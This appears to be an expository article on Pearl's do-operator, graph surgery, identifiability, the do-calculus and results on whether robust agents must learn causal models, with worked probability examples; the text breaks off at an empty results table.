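# The do-operator and the actions of agents: what an intervention on a causal graph presupposes

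## What the do-operator does to a causal graph

The do-operator is notation from the theory of causal models, which describe mathematically which things in a system influence which others, and how. The expression do(X = x) means that the variable X is set to the value x from outside the system, whereas X = x alone means that X is found to have that value. Epidemiologists use the operator to state questions about treatments, economists use it for questions about policies, and some decision theorists use it to state what an agent should expect from each of its options.

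Ordinary probability theory cannot express this distinction. A probability distribution over the possible states of the world determines how expectations should change after any observation. One discards the states that conflict with the observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. This is conditioning, and P(Y = y | X = x) denotes the result, the probability of Y = y among the cases where X = x. But the distribution does not determine what follows when somebody acts. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994, compared a report that somebody has seen a barometer reading of x with a report that somebody has set the reading to x by hand. Conditioning on the reading treats the two reports alike, although a reading produced by squeezing the barometer is no guide to an incoming storm.

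### Graphs, mechanisms and models

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y when X is a direct cause of Y. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and its descendants are the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. The standard theory works with graphs that have no loops, so no variable is among its own causes. "Direct" is relative to the choice of variables: an arrow from smoking to cancer turns into a chain once somebody adds tar in the lungs to the diagram. Most of the content of a graph lies in the arrows it lacks. To leave out an arrow is to claim that there is no direct influence. In the convention of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a graph made only of ordinary arrows also rules out any common cause missing from the diagram. (A hidden common cause gets a double-headed arrow.)

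Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule by which it gets its value from its parents. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The flame's level, from 0 to 3, is set by Flame = Gas level × Igniter, where Igniter is 1 if somebody presses it and 0 otherwise. The mechanism for the meat is Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on, where 0 is raw and 3 is well done. The graph for these equations has arrows from Gas level and Igniter to Flame, and from Flame and Meat on to Meat cooked. The graph contains less information than the equations because its arrows don't show that the inputs are multiplied.

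*On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model by four components: background variables U, determined by factors outside the model; the variables of interest, V; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its parents and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. U is the only source of randomness, because the functions determine the value of every variable in V once the background values are set.

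*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) presents the model as a short computer program. The program draws some random numbers and then runs through a list of assignments, one for each variable, with causes before effects. Suppose that carriers of some gene smoke with probability 0.8 and other people with probability 0.2. The line for smoking would take a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and make a carrier a smoker if it is below 0.8, and anyone else a smoker if it is below 0.2. A table of conditional probabilities and a function with a random input are thus two ways to write the same mechanism, at least for questions about what one would see or what an intervention would bring about.

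### Cutting arrows and replacing mechanisms

The operation do(X = x) has two standard definitions. In a causal graph, it deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows alone. In a structural causal model, it replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions alone. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the main frameworks in the field, lists deleting arrows as the way causal graphs represent an intervention and replacing an equation as the way structural equation models do.

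Suppose that the grill's gas is connected, the knob is at high, the igniter is pressed in and the meat is on. The flame is then 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now somebody sets the flame to low by other means (the encyclopedia's example is kerosene and a match). Flame = 1 replaces the equation for the flame, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because nothing upstream of the flame has changed. A cook who merely noticed a low flame, however, would conclude that the gas was low. Observing a variable supports inferences about its causes as well as its effects, whereas intervening on it changes only what lies downstream.

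The idea of modelling a policy by altering an equation comes from econometrics, where Trygve Haavelmo used it in 1943. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Pearl traces the link between this idea and graphs to a slide in a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes. Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl used the notation do(X = x) in a 1992 paper. In 1993, Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published a general theorem on how manipulation changes a distribution.

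### The truncated factorisation

Both definitions lead to a formula. If the background influences on the different variables are independent of one another, the probability of any complete assignment of values v = (v₁, …, vₙ) is a product with one factor for each variable:

$$P(v) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Each factor is a mechanism in the form of a conditional probability. An intervention on X knocks out the factor that described how X used to get its value and keeps the rest:

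$$P(v \mid do(x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i) \quad \text{if } v \text{ is consistent with } x$$

and P(v | do(x)) = 0 for any v in which X has some other value. If the intervention sets several variables at once, all of their factors drop out. This is the truncated factorisation. The same formula goes by two other names, which *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists: the g-formula, after work by James Robins in 1986, and the manipulated density, the term of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. The probabilities it yields make up the interventional distribution. Its licence to keep the other factors comes from modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change while all the others stay as they were. *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) builds the assumption into the reading of the graph, where each factor stands for an autonomous process.

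A small rearrangement shows how close this is to conditioning, and where it departs from it. For assignments in which X = x, and where the probabilities in the denominators are above zero,

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{P(v)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(v \mid do(x)) = \frac{P(v)}{P(x \mid pa_X)}$$

Conditioning on X = x divides the probability of every case in which X = x by the same number, P(x), so these cases keep their relative weights. The do-operator instead divides each case's probability by P(x | pa_X), the probability of x given the values of X's parents in that case. Cases in which x was likely therefore lose weight relative to cases in which it was unlikely. The two distributions are the same when X does not depend on its parents, because P(x | pa_X) then equals P(x).

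### A gene, smoking and cancer

In a fictional population, half the people carry a certain gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.20 and others with probability 0.05, whether or not they smoke (in reality, smoking does cause cancer). The graph has two arrows, one from the gene to smoking and one from the gene to cancer.

In a population of 1,000, the expected numbers come out as follows.

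| Gene | Smokes | People, left alone | Cancers, left alone | People under do(smoke) | Cancers under do(smoke) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 80 | 500 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

When nobody intervenes, 85 of the 500 smokers get cancer (a probability of 0.17), compared with 40 of the 500 non-smokers (0.08). Smoking is therefore a useful predictor of cancer, and an insurer who knew nothing about anyone's genes would be right to charge smokers more.

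If an intervention makes everyone smoke, it removes the arrow from the gene to smoking. The smokers, who were mostly carriers before, are now the whole population, half of whom carry the gene. The probability of cancer under do(smoke) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The sum is the same under do(not smoke), so neither policy changes the cancer rate from the 0.125 seen when nobody intervenes.

The division formula gives the same figures. The joint probability of carrying the gene, smoking and getting cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.08. For non-carriers, the corresponding probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005. Conditioning divides both by P(smoke) = 0.5, which gives 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The do-operator divides each by that group's probability of smoking, 0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for non-carriers, which gives 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125. The two results differ only because they weight carriers and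 non-carriers differently.

The gene is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and here it accounts for the entire gap of nine percentage points between smokers and non-smokers. The sum above requires figures for the gene, so someone with records only of smoking and cancer could not compute it. The problem of identifiability is whether the available data are enough to compute an interventional probability another way. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) describes this problem for graphs with unobserved common causes.

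Confounding can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment as well as exaggerate it. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet giving the drug to everyone would produce a survival rate of 25%, and giving it to nobody a rate of 40%. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and in this model only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, the symptom that usually leads doctors to prescribe the drug. About three quarters of those who take it are therefore resistant patients, who do well on it. The drug harms everyone else, and do(drug) averages over the whole population, three quarters of which is not resistant.

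Seeing and doing can also agree, and two toy populations in Hardt and Recht show that this can depend on the direction of one arrow. In both populations, exercise prevents heart disease, and people who do not exercise develop it with probability 1/3. In the first, half the people exercise, and only those who do not exercise can become overweight. Anyone observed to be overweight therefore does not exercise and has a 1/3 probability of heart disease, whereas do(overweight) leaves the probability at the population's rate of 1/6. In the second, the arrow runs from weight to exercise. Only overweight people exercise, and half of them do. Weight now has no parents in the graph, so there is no arrow for the do-operator to cut, and observing and setting both give 1/6.

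### What sort of thing do(x) is

The original probability space contains no event do(X = x). The variable "smokes", for example, has the values yes and no, but no value for "smokes because someone intervened". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the notation P(Y = y | do(X = x)) misleading, since it puts do(X = x) to the right of the bar, as if it were an event to condition on.

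Pearl supplied the missing event by adding to the graph a new parent of X, called F, which stands for an outside force. F has one value for each possible intervention and one further value, idle. When F is idle, X follows its usual mechanism. When F has the value do(x), X equals x with probability 1, whatever values its other parents take. Conditioning on F = do(x) in the larger graph then gives the truncated factorisation. The construction also makes visible an assumption that is easy to miss in the notation. F has an arrow only to X, and no arrow runs into F. In the smoking example, whoever imposes smoking must not do so because of the gene, and may affect cancer only through the smoking.

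Interventional probabilities are the middle rung of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation. Association concerns what to expect on seeing X = x, intervention concerns what would happen if somebody set X to x, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had X been different, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues repeat an example that distinguishes counterfactuals from interventions. Somebody offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails rather than heads doesn't change your chances in general, so the interventional effect is zero, but given that heads lost this time, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Evaluating a counterfactual of this kind requires the functions and background variables, not just the conditional probabilities in a graph, because one has to hold the actual coin flip fixed while changing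 the guess.

### Whether the two definitions agree

Textbooks commonly treat arrow-cutting and mechanism replacement as two descriptions of one operation. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) objects that they cannot literally be the same, because arrow-cutting takes and returns a graph, while mechanism replacement takes and returns a family of functions.

Surgery also leaves out the value that an intervention imposes. It depends only on which variables are set, so do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) leave identical graphs. In Makhija's chain A → B → C, C is always twice B. Setting B to 7 makes C equal to 14 and setting B to 3 makes C equal to 6, but both interventions delete the arrow from A to B and leave only B → C. The imposed value appears in B's new mechanism, not in the graph. For this reason, working definitions often change both the graph and the mechanism. *Identifying Causal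 Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), for example, removes the arrows into X and then gives X a new probability table, with 1 for the imposed value and 0 for every other.

What the operations can share is the pattern of dependence that they leave behind. In Makhija's definition, a variable depends on another if changing the other one alone, with everything else held fixed, can change the value that the variable's mechanism returns. Drawing an arrow for each such dependence gives the dependency graph of the mechanisms. If F is the original family of mechanisms, T the set of variables that the intervention sets, and F′ the family after replacement, the theorem reads

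$$\text{Graph}(F') = \text{Surgery}(\text{Graph}(F),\, T)$$

The proof takes a few lines. A variable in T now has a constant as its mechanism, so it depends on nothing, and surgery has removed every arrow into it. A variable outside T keeps its mechanism and its incoming arrows. Makhija checked the main results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This made precise a conjecture from Anna Zhang's 2025 MIT master's thesis.

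The more useful part, for anyone who works with causal graphs, concerns graphs that a modeller supplies. In practice people draw the graph before they know the mechanisms, and when in doubt they put an arrow in. Makhija's definition of a causal model allows this. Every real dependence must have an arrow, but an arrow may go unused, meaning that the mechanism at its head does not in fact respond to the variable at its tail. Surgery on such a graph gives the true dependencies after a particular intervention exactly when every unused arrow points into a variable that the intervention sets, because surgery then deletes it along with the others. For surgery to give the right answer under every intervention, the supplied graph must have no unused arrows at all. (The empty intervention, which sets nothing, already forces this: with no surgery to remove it, any unused arrow is still there.)

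Suppose that a cautious modeller adds an arrow from smoking to cancer in the example above, while the cancer probabilities remain 0.20 for carriers and 0.05 for others whether or not they smoke. The operation do(smoke) cuts the arrow from the gene to smoking but keeps the added arrow, because that arrow leaves smoking rather than entering it. The resulting graph wrongly suggests that smoking may affect cancer. But Makhija proves that the model with the supplied graph and the model with the true dependency graph produce the same outcomes, since both run on the same mechanisms, so the probability of cancer is still 0.125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the problem by adopting the convention that an equation may not mention a variable that makes no difference to the result.

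Another theorem in the paper shows that if no chain of real dependencies leads from a variable to an outcome, setting that variable cannot change the outcome in any background state. So if the smoking example is written as a structural causal model in which smoking plays no part in the function for cancer, each person has the same cancer outcome under do(smoke) and do(not smoke). Equal averages alone would allow some people to gain while others lose. The converse of the theorem does not hold. For example, if B copies A, and Y is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match, then Y depends on A both directly and through B, but do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) both give Y = 0.

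## What must be known before do(X = x) has a value

Every structural causal model of smoking and cancer gives cancer a definite probability under do(smoke). But people who want that probability seldom start with such a model. They have records of who smoked and who fell ill, and some beliefs about what causes what. These do not always determine the probability.

### What a fully known setting contains

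In the smoking example, the answer came from the sum

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{smoke})) = \sum_g P(g)\, P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoke}, g)$$

where g runs over carriers and non-carriers of the gene. To write this down at all, somebody has to have thought of the gene, and has to be able to sort people into carriers and non-carriers, smokers and non-smokers. (If "smokes" covers both one cigarette a week and forty a day, it isn't clear which intervention the sum is about.)

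The arrows determine which probabilities belong in the sum. The gene must be included because it has arrows into both smoking and cancer. The missing arrows matter as much. There is no arrow from smoking to the gene, so half the people would still be carriers if everyone had to smoke. If smoking switched the gene on, the weight of 0.5 for carriers would be wrong. A feedback loop between the variables would invalidate the formula altogether.

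The graph also has to show any unmeasured common cause. Suppose that stressful jobs lead people to smoke and also cause cancer in ways that don't involve smoking. Carriers who smoke by choice would then have more stressful jobs, on average, than carriers in general, and their cancer rate would be a poor estimate of the rate if every carrier had to smoke.

Once the arrows are known, we can calculate P(cancer | do(smoke)) from either the mechanisms or the observed distribution. If we know the mechanisms, we can run them with smoking fixed and need no records. If we know nothing more about the mechanisms than the arrows, records of all three variables are enough, because they give us P(g) and P(cancer | smoke, g).

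Even then, every case in the sum has to occur. Suppose that every carrier smoked and nobody else did. The sum includes the cancer rate among non-carriers who smoke, but there would be no such people. Carriers would contribute 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and non-carriers anything from 0 to 0.5, so the records would be consistent with any answer from 0.10 to 0.60. The division formula would fail for the same reason, since it would divide by P(smoke | no gene) = 0. More records of the same kind would not supply the missing rate. Only knowledge of the mechanism could, such as knowing that smoking makes no difference to non-carriers.

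### One table, three graphs

Now suppose that nobody can measure the gene. The remaining data cover only smoking and cancer in 1,000 people: 85 smokers with cancer and 415 without, and 40 non-smokers with cancer and 460 without. At least three graphs fit these data exactly.

| Graph | Cancer under do(smoke) | Smoking under do(cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause, no arrow between the two | 0.125 | 0.50 |
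| Arrow from cancer to smoking | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| Arrow from smoking to cancer | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If a hidden gene causes both smoking and cancer, making everyone smoke leaves the cancer rate at the population's 0.125, as before. The same holds if cancer causes smoking (perhaps early symptoms make people anxious, and they smoke to calm down), because the do-operator cuts that arrow. But if smoking causes cancer, and nothing in the graph causes smoking, there is no arrow to cut and the cancer rate becomes the smokers' rate of 0.17.

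A table of a million people would fit all three graphs just as well. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) point out in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* that the joint probability of two variables A and T equals both P(a | t)P(t) and P(t | a)P(a), so any such table fits an arrow in either direction. One can sometimes recover the direction by assuming more about the functions, for example that each effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise. Without such assumptions, observational data almost always leave some questions about interventions open, according to the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues.

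If smoking may cause cancer and a hidden cause may also affect both, the table determines only a range for the probability of cancer under do(smoke). The 500 people who smoke anyway still have 85 cancers. The table doesn't constrain how many of the other 500 would get cancer if they smoked, so the total could be anywhere from 85 to 585 out of 1,000, a probability between 0.085 and 0.585.

A trial that forced a random sample of people to smoke would show whether the answer is 0.125 or 0.17. It would not distinguish a hidden gene from an arrow running from cancer to smoking. Distinguishing them would take an intervention on cancer, as the last column of the table shows. But someone who only wants to know how smoking affects cancer doesn't need to distinguish them, since both graphs give the same answer.

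### What the do-calculus gets from partial knowledge

The do-calculus is a set of three rules that can sometimes rewrite an expression containing do(...) as one containing only ordinary probabilities. Applying the rules requires knowing the graph, including where hidden common causes may lie, but not measuring those causes.

The rules rely on d-separation, a test for whether one variable carries information about another. Information can travel along any path, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on B blocks a chain (A → B → C) or a path through a common cause (A ← B → C). A path through a common effect (A → B ← C) is blocked unless one conditions on B or one of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given the variables conditioned on.

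Hitchcock (2018), in *The do-calculus*, gives the rules in two equivalent forms. In words, with X for any other interventions in force, they are:

1. **Dropping an observation.** One may ignore the observed value of Z if Z and Y are d-separated once the arrows into X are gone.
2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** One may treat do(Z = z) as a plain observation of Z = z if Z and Y are d-separated once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are gone. What this rules out is an open path from Z to Y that does not begin with an arrow out of Z.
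3. **Dropping an action.** One may delete do(Z = z) if the intervention has no way to make a difference to Y. To check, one adds an outside node with an arrow into Z, like Pearl's F, removes the arrows into X, and looks for an open path from the new node to Y.

All three tests take account of any further variables that one has already observed.

To see the rules at work, let smoking do some harm after all. Carriers now get cancer with probability 0.30 if they smoke and 0.20 if they don't, and non-carriers with probability 0.10 and 0.05. The gene affects smoking as before, and somebody has measured it. Ordinary probability theory gives

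$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{smoke})) = \sum_g P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{smoke}), g)\, P(g \mid do(\text{smoke}))$$

Rule 3 turns P(g | do(smoke)) into P(g), because an intervention on smoking has no open path to the gene. Rule 2 turns P(cancer | do(smoke), g) into P(cancer | smoke, g), because the only path from smoking to cancer that begins with an arrow into smoking runs through the gene, and the expression already conditions on g. With no do left, the sum is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20 for do(smoke), and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 for do(not smoke). Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 7.5 percentage points, less than the 18-point difference between smokers (0.26) and non-smokers (0.08).

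This is a back-door adjustment. It works for any set of measured variables that blocks every path with an arrow into X and contains no descendants of X. A graph often allows several such sets, and each must give the same answer. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, recommends comparing their answers to test the graph, since a disagreement means some assumption is false.

A hidden gene need not be fatal either. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene has no influence on tar except through smoking. One can then work in two steps. The effect of smoking on tar has no confounder, so the observed rates will do. The effect of tar on cancer does have one, because a path leads from tar back through smoking to the gene and on to cancer, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Chaining the two gives

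$$P(\text{cancer} \mid do(s)) = \sum_t P(t \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(\text{cancer} \mid t, s')\, P(s')$$

which is the front-door formula. Observational data cannot refute this graph, as Pearl notes, but a trial can: if randomising smoking gives a different cancer rate from the formula, the graph is wrong.

In 2006, Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the do-calculus is complete, which means that if its rules cannot remove every do from an expression, nobody can compute that expression from the graph and the observed distribution alone. The rules cannot remove every do in the earlier case with a hidden gene, an arrow from smoking to cancer, and no record of tar. Hitchcock also mentions weaker calculi, by Zhang (2008) and by Hyttinen and colleagues (2015), for people who don't have a graph. These use only the causal structure that one can reliably infer from the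 probabilities.

Experiments on one variable can also stand in for experiments on another. Pearl considers a machine that has learned by trial and error what happens to X and Y when it manipulates Z, and that now needs the effect of setting X directly, which it has never tried. With the right graph, the answer is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \frac{P(y, x \mid do(z))}{P(x \mid do(z))}$$

The right-hand side is the probability of y among the cases with X = x in the experiments on Z. The formula follows from rules 2 and 3 if Z influences Y only through X, and X and Y share no hidden cause. Z itself may share hidden causes with X and with Y, because do(z) cuts the arrows into Z. The experiment is useful here because, when Z shares hidden causes with both, neither the conditional probability P(y | x) nor an adjustment for Z would generally be right.

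Suppose a greenhouse controller has experimented with a heating valve (Z) to learn how temperature (X) affects seedling survival (Y). With the valve open, the temperature was high in 60% of runs, and in 45% of runs it was high and the seedlings survived. The estimated survival rate if the temperature is set high by some other means is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The runs with the valve closed must give the same ratio, which is a useful check. But if sunshine both warms the greenhouse and helps the seedlings survive, X and Y have a common cause and the formula fails. Pearl gives a second graph in which no algorithm can get the effect of X from experiments on Z. A learner without a causal model cannot tell which of the two situations it is in.

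### Choosing without knowing the graph

An agent may have to act before it has settled on a graph. The classical theory of choice has a way to deal with ignorance. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality chooses as if they had a probability for every uncertain event and a utility for every outcome, and maximised expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues extend this to uncertainty about causal structure. Their rational agent picks the action a with the highest value of

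$$\sum_c u(c) \sum_G P(G)\, P_G(c \mid do(a))$$

Here c runs over the outcomes, u(c) is the utility of each, G runs over the causal models the agent thinks possible, and P(G) is its degree of belief in each. The agent works out what the action would do if each model were true, then averages the results.

Suppose someone has only the table of 1,000 people, and gives a probability of 0.3 to the graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer and 0.7 to the other two graphs together. Their probability of cancer is 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.1385 if they smoke and 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.1115 if they don't. Smoking raises their expected cancer risk by 2.7 percentage points, and they should give it up unless they enjoy it enough to accept that. The result is the same however the 0.7 is divided between the graph with a hidden gene and the graph with an arrow from cancer to smoking.

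The agent must supply much of what the theorem needs. Each G must be a complete model, with numbers as well as arrows, because a graph alone may give only a range, such as 0.085 to 0.585. The causal content comes from an axiom that Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add to Savage's, which states that to choose is to intervene on a variable of the true causal model. Savage's own axioms have no causal reading, so the theorem cannot show that rational agents must think of their choices as interventions.

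Beliefs about causes can also change while the agent acts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers an agent that cannot fully observe the state of its environment and does not know which mechanisms have changed since it last had a good model. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible changes, which the model represents as interventions. For plans of finite length, the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of these beliefs. Standard planning algorithms for partly observed environments depend on this property, so they still apply.

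### Whether a capable agent must have learned the graph

Many artificial agents cope with new situations although nobody has given them a causal graph. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, such agents must have learned the equivalent of one in training.

The setting is a causal graph with one decision, one utility, and any number of other variables that make up the environment. The agent sees some of these variables before it decides. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. After training, the environment shifts because somebody intervenes on one or more of its variables. The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to the value it would have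 had. The theorem also covers mixtures, which pick a local intervention at random.

Two assumptions restrict the task. The decision must not affect utility through the environment, which allows predicting an illness but rules out treating it. The best policy must also depend on the environment's distribution, since otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about the environment. For almost all models that meet these assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal graph over the variables upstream of utility, along with their joint distribution. The exceptions are finely tuned cases. For example, if X affects only the variance of Y, and only the average of Y matters to utility, the agent's choices never reveal that X affects Y.

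*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition by working backwards from the utility. To keep utility high under any disturbance, an agent must account for how the utility's parents affect it, how their own parents affect them, and so on upstream.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small case. An agent has to guess whether A is 0 or 1, and a questioner who can see only its guesses wants to know whether B influences A. In fact, A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0, and with probability 0.1 when B is 1. The questioner announces that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. When q is 1, the agent guesses 0. As q falls, the agent switches to guessing 1 at the point where 0.7q =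 0.5, which is q = 5/7. The questioner divides 0.5 by 5/7 and recovers the 0.7. The questioner then repeats the procedure, with B set to 1 with probability q and A otherwise set to 0. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.9 that A is 1 when B is 1. The two settings of B lead to different distributions of A, so there must be an arrow from B to A.

Real agents are not optimal, and Richens and Everitt also have a version of the result for agents that fall short. If an agent's regret is small under every shift, one can recover an approximate causal model, though it may miss weak arrows. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge these patients' risks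 well without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

How much the theorem proves about an actual agent depends on how many shifts the agent can handle. The theorem requires good performance under interventions on every environment variable, including those the agent cannot see. An agent that handles only a few shifts need only have learned part of the graph. "Learned" here means that someone who knew the agent's policy under every shift could reconstruct the model from those policies. The agent need not contain or consult anything like a diagram. Whoever reconstructs the model must already know the variables and the utility function to describe the shifts and interpret the policies, so the theorem assumes this part of the inventory.

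The theorem also does not solve the three-graph problem. An agent trained only on the smoking and cancer table cannot learn which graph is right, so it cannot adapt to all the shifts either, as Richens and Everitt point out for a similar case. The missing information has to come from experiments, data from shifted environments or built-in assumptions.

Several later papers relax the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, as those of most agents of interest do. The workshop paper with the guessing example states the assumptions that a similar extension requires. In one of its illustrations, a sprinkler waters a lawn, and the decision affects utility partly through the wetness of the grass. The algorithm for recovering the graph takes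 as given the arrows among the decision's immediate neighbours (its parents, its children and its children's other parents) and the probability tables of the decision's children. Ceriscioli and Mohan therefore assume that the direct effects of the agent's action are known, and recover the rest.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. Their environment stays the same and is fully visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can consist of up to n steps in sequence. If the agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then its policy determines the probability P of each transition (from one state to another, given an action) to within

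$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.10 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. The proof uses either-or goals, which amount to bets on whether the transition will happen at most k times in a series of attempts or more often. The value of k at which the agent switches bets indicates roughly how probable the transition is. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned the transition probabilities, because Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever those probabilities are.

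They also show that an agent needs less causal knowledge for new goals than for new environments. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. The agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, but almost any set of these probabilities fits an arrow from Y to X equally well, as with the table of smoking and cancer. The direction of the arrow starts to matter when somebody intervenes on X or Y alone.

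In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a similar theorem from weaker premises. The agent may choose at random and may fail badly at some goals, provided that its average regret is low. The transition probabilities are causal only if we also assume that taking action a amounts, at least approximately, to do(A = a). Under that assumption, the policy determines the interventional probabilities but not, in general, the counterfactuals. When the agent cannot see the whole state, low regret no longer determines the transition probabilities. Nayebi shows that in this case the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require different predictions, to the extent that the goals test for the difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related case, in which the agent must work out from its own experience how its environment differs from others.

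### Where learning the graph does not pay

These theorems concern agents that must handle almost any situation. An agent with one fixed task can try its actions and observe the results. Each trial of do(a) is a sample from the distribution that the graph would have helped to compute.

A causal bandit is a standard model of such a task. In each round the agent sets the values of some variables, observes the rest, and receives a reward whose average depends on the reward's parents. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. If the agent can set all of the reward's parents, and there are no hidden variables, some setting of those parents is an optimal action. Earlier algorithms were therefore designed to find the parents before or while looking for the best values.

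Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, prove that trying to identify the reward's parents, the variables it directly depends on, can be a mistake. Their construction has n variables that are all 0 unless something changes them, and the agent may set k of them per round. If it sets one particular group of k variables to 1, all the others become 1 too, and the expected reward is 1. Because every variable is then 1, this action doesn't reveal which ones are the parents. To find out, the agent has to try other actions, all of which have an expected reward of 0. An algorithm that identifies the parents as reliably as uniform experimentation does must therefore have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

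The result is easiest to understand when the agent can set every variable in each round. Suppose there are eight variables with three possible values each, and only one variable affects the reward. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to set them all, and a third of these give that variable its best value. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm of Shahverdikondori and colleagues would draw about 14 settings at random and run an ordinary bandit method on those. The chance that all 14 miss the best value is about 0.3%. The agent can therefore find an optimal action without learning which variable affects the reward. When the agent can intervene on every variable, as it can here, even complete knowledge of the graph does not improve the worst-case regret by more than logarithmic factors.

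They also ran simulations with eight variables, in which the agent could set three or six at a time. Practical variants of their algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of two alternatives. One alternative identifies the parents first, and the other treats every action as unrelated to the others.

The conflict between learning the graph and earning reward is partly an artefact of the construction. If every variable sometimes takes each of its values without intervention, an agent that keeps playing the best action will see the irrelevant variables change without any effect on the reward, and will learn about the graph without giving up any reward. The proofs also assume that all interventions are hard and that there are no hidden variables, so the agent's own inclinations can't be evidence about any. None of this contradicts Richens and Everitt, because the bandit problem requires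 only one good action in one unchanging environment. If the reward's mechanism changed, an agent that had learned only the best action would have to start experimenting again.

An agent must often predict the results of actions somewhat unlike those it has tried, a case between a fixed task and unlimited shifts. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested what causal structure adds in this case by comparing forward models, which predict the next state from the current state and an action. A model with no causal structure can in principle learn the right interventional probabilities if its input includes the full state, no hidden factor drives both action and outcome, and its data cover the relevant actions. A causal model should have the advantage when data are scarce or actions come in new combinations, because it can put together mechanisms it learned separately.

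The environments were seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The main training data were 10,000 steps in which, half the time, one variable, chosen at random, was set to a random value. A planner then used each model to simulate six candidate actions three steps ahead, rejected those that looked unsafe, and picked the best of the rest or declined to act. The safety condition concerned a variable with many upstream causes, so the planner had to foresee indirect effects. In some tests the actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training.

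Madapathi scored the planners by their excess safety violations, on a scale where 0 is the violation rate of a planner that knows the true mechanisms and 1 is the rate of a planner that expects actions to have no effect.

| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
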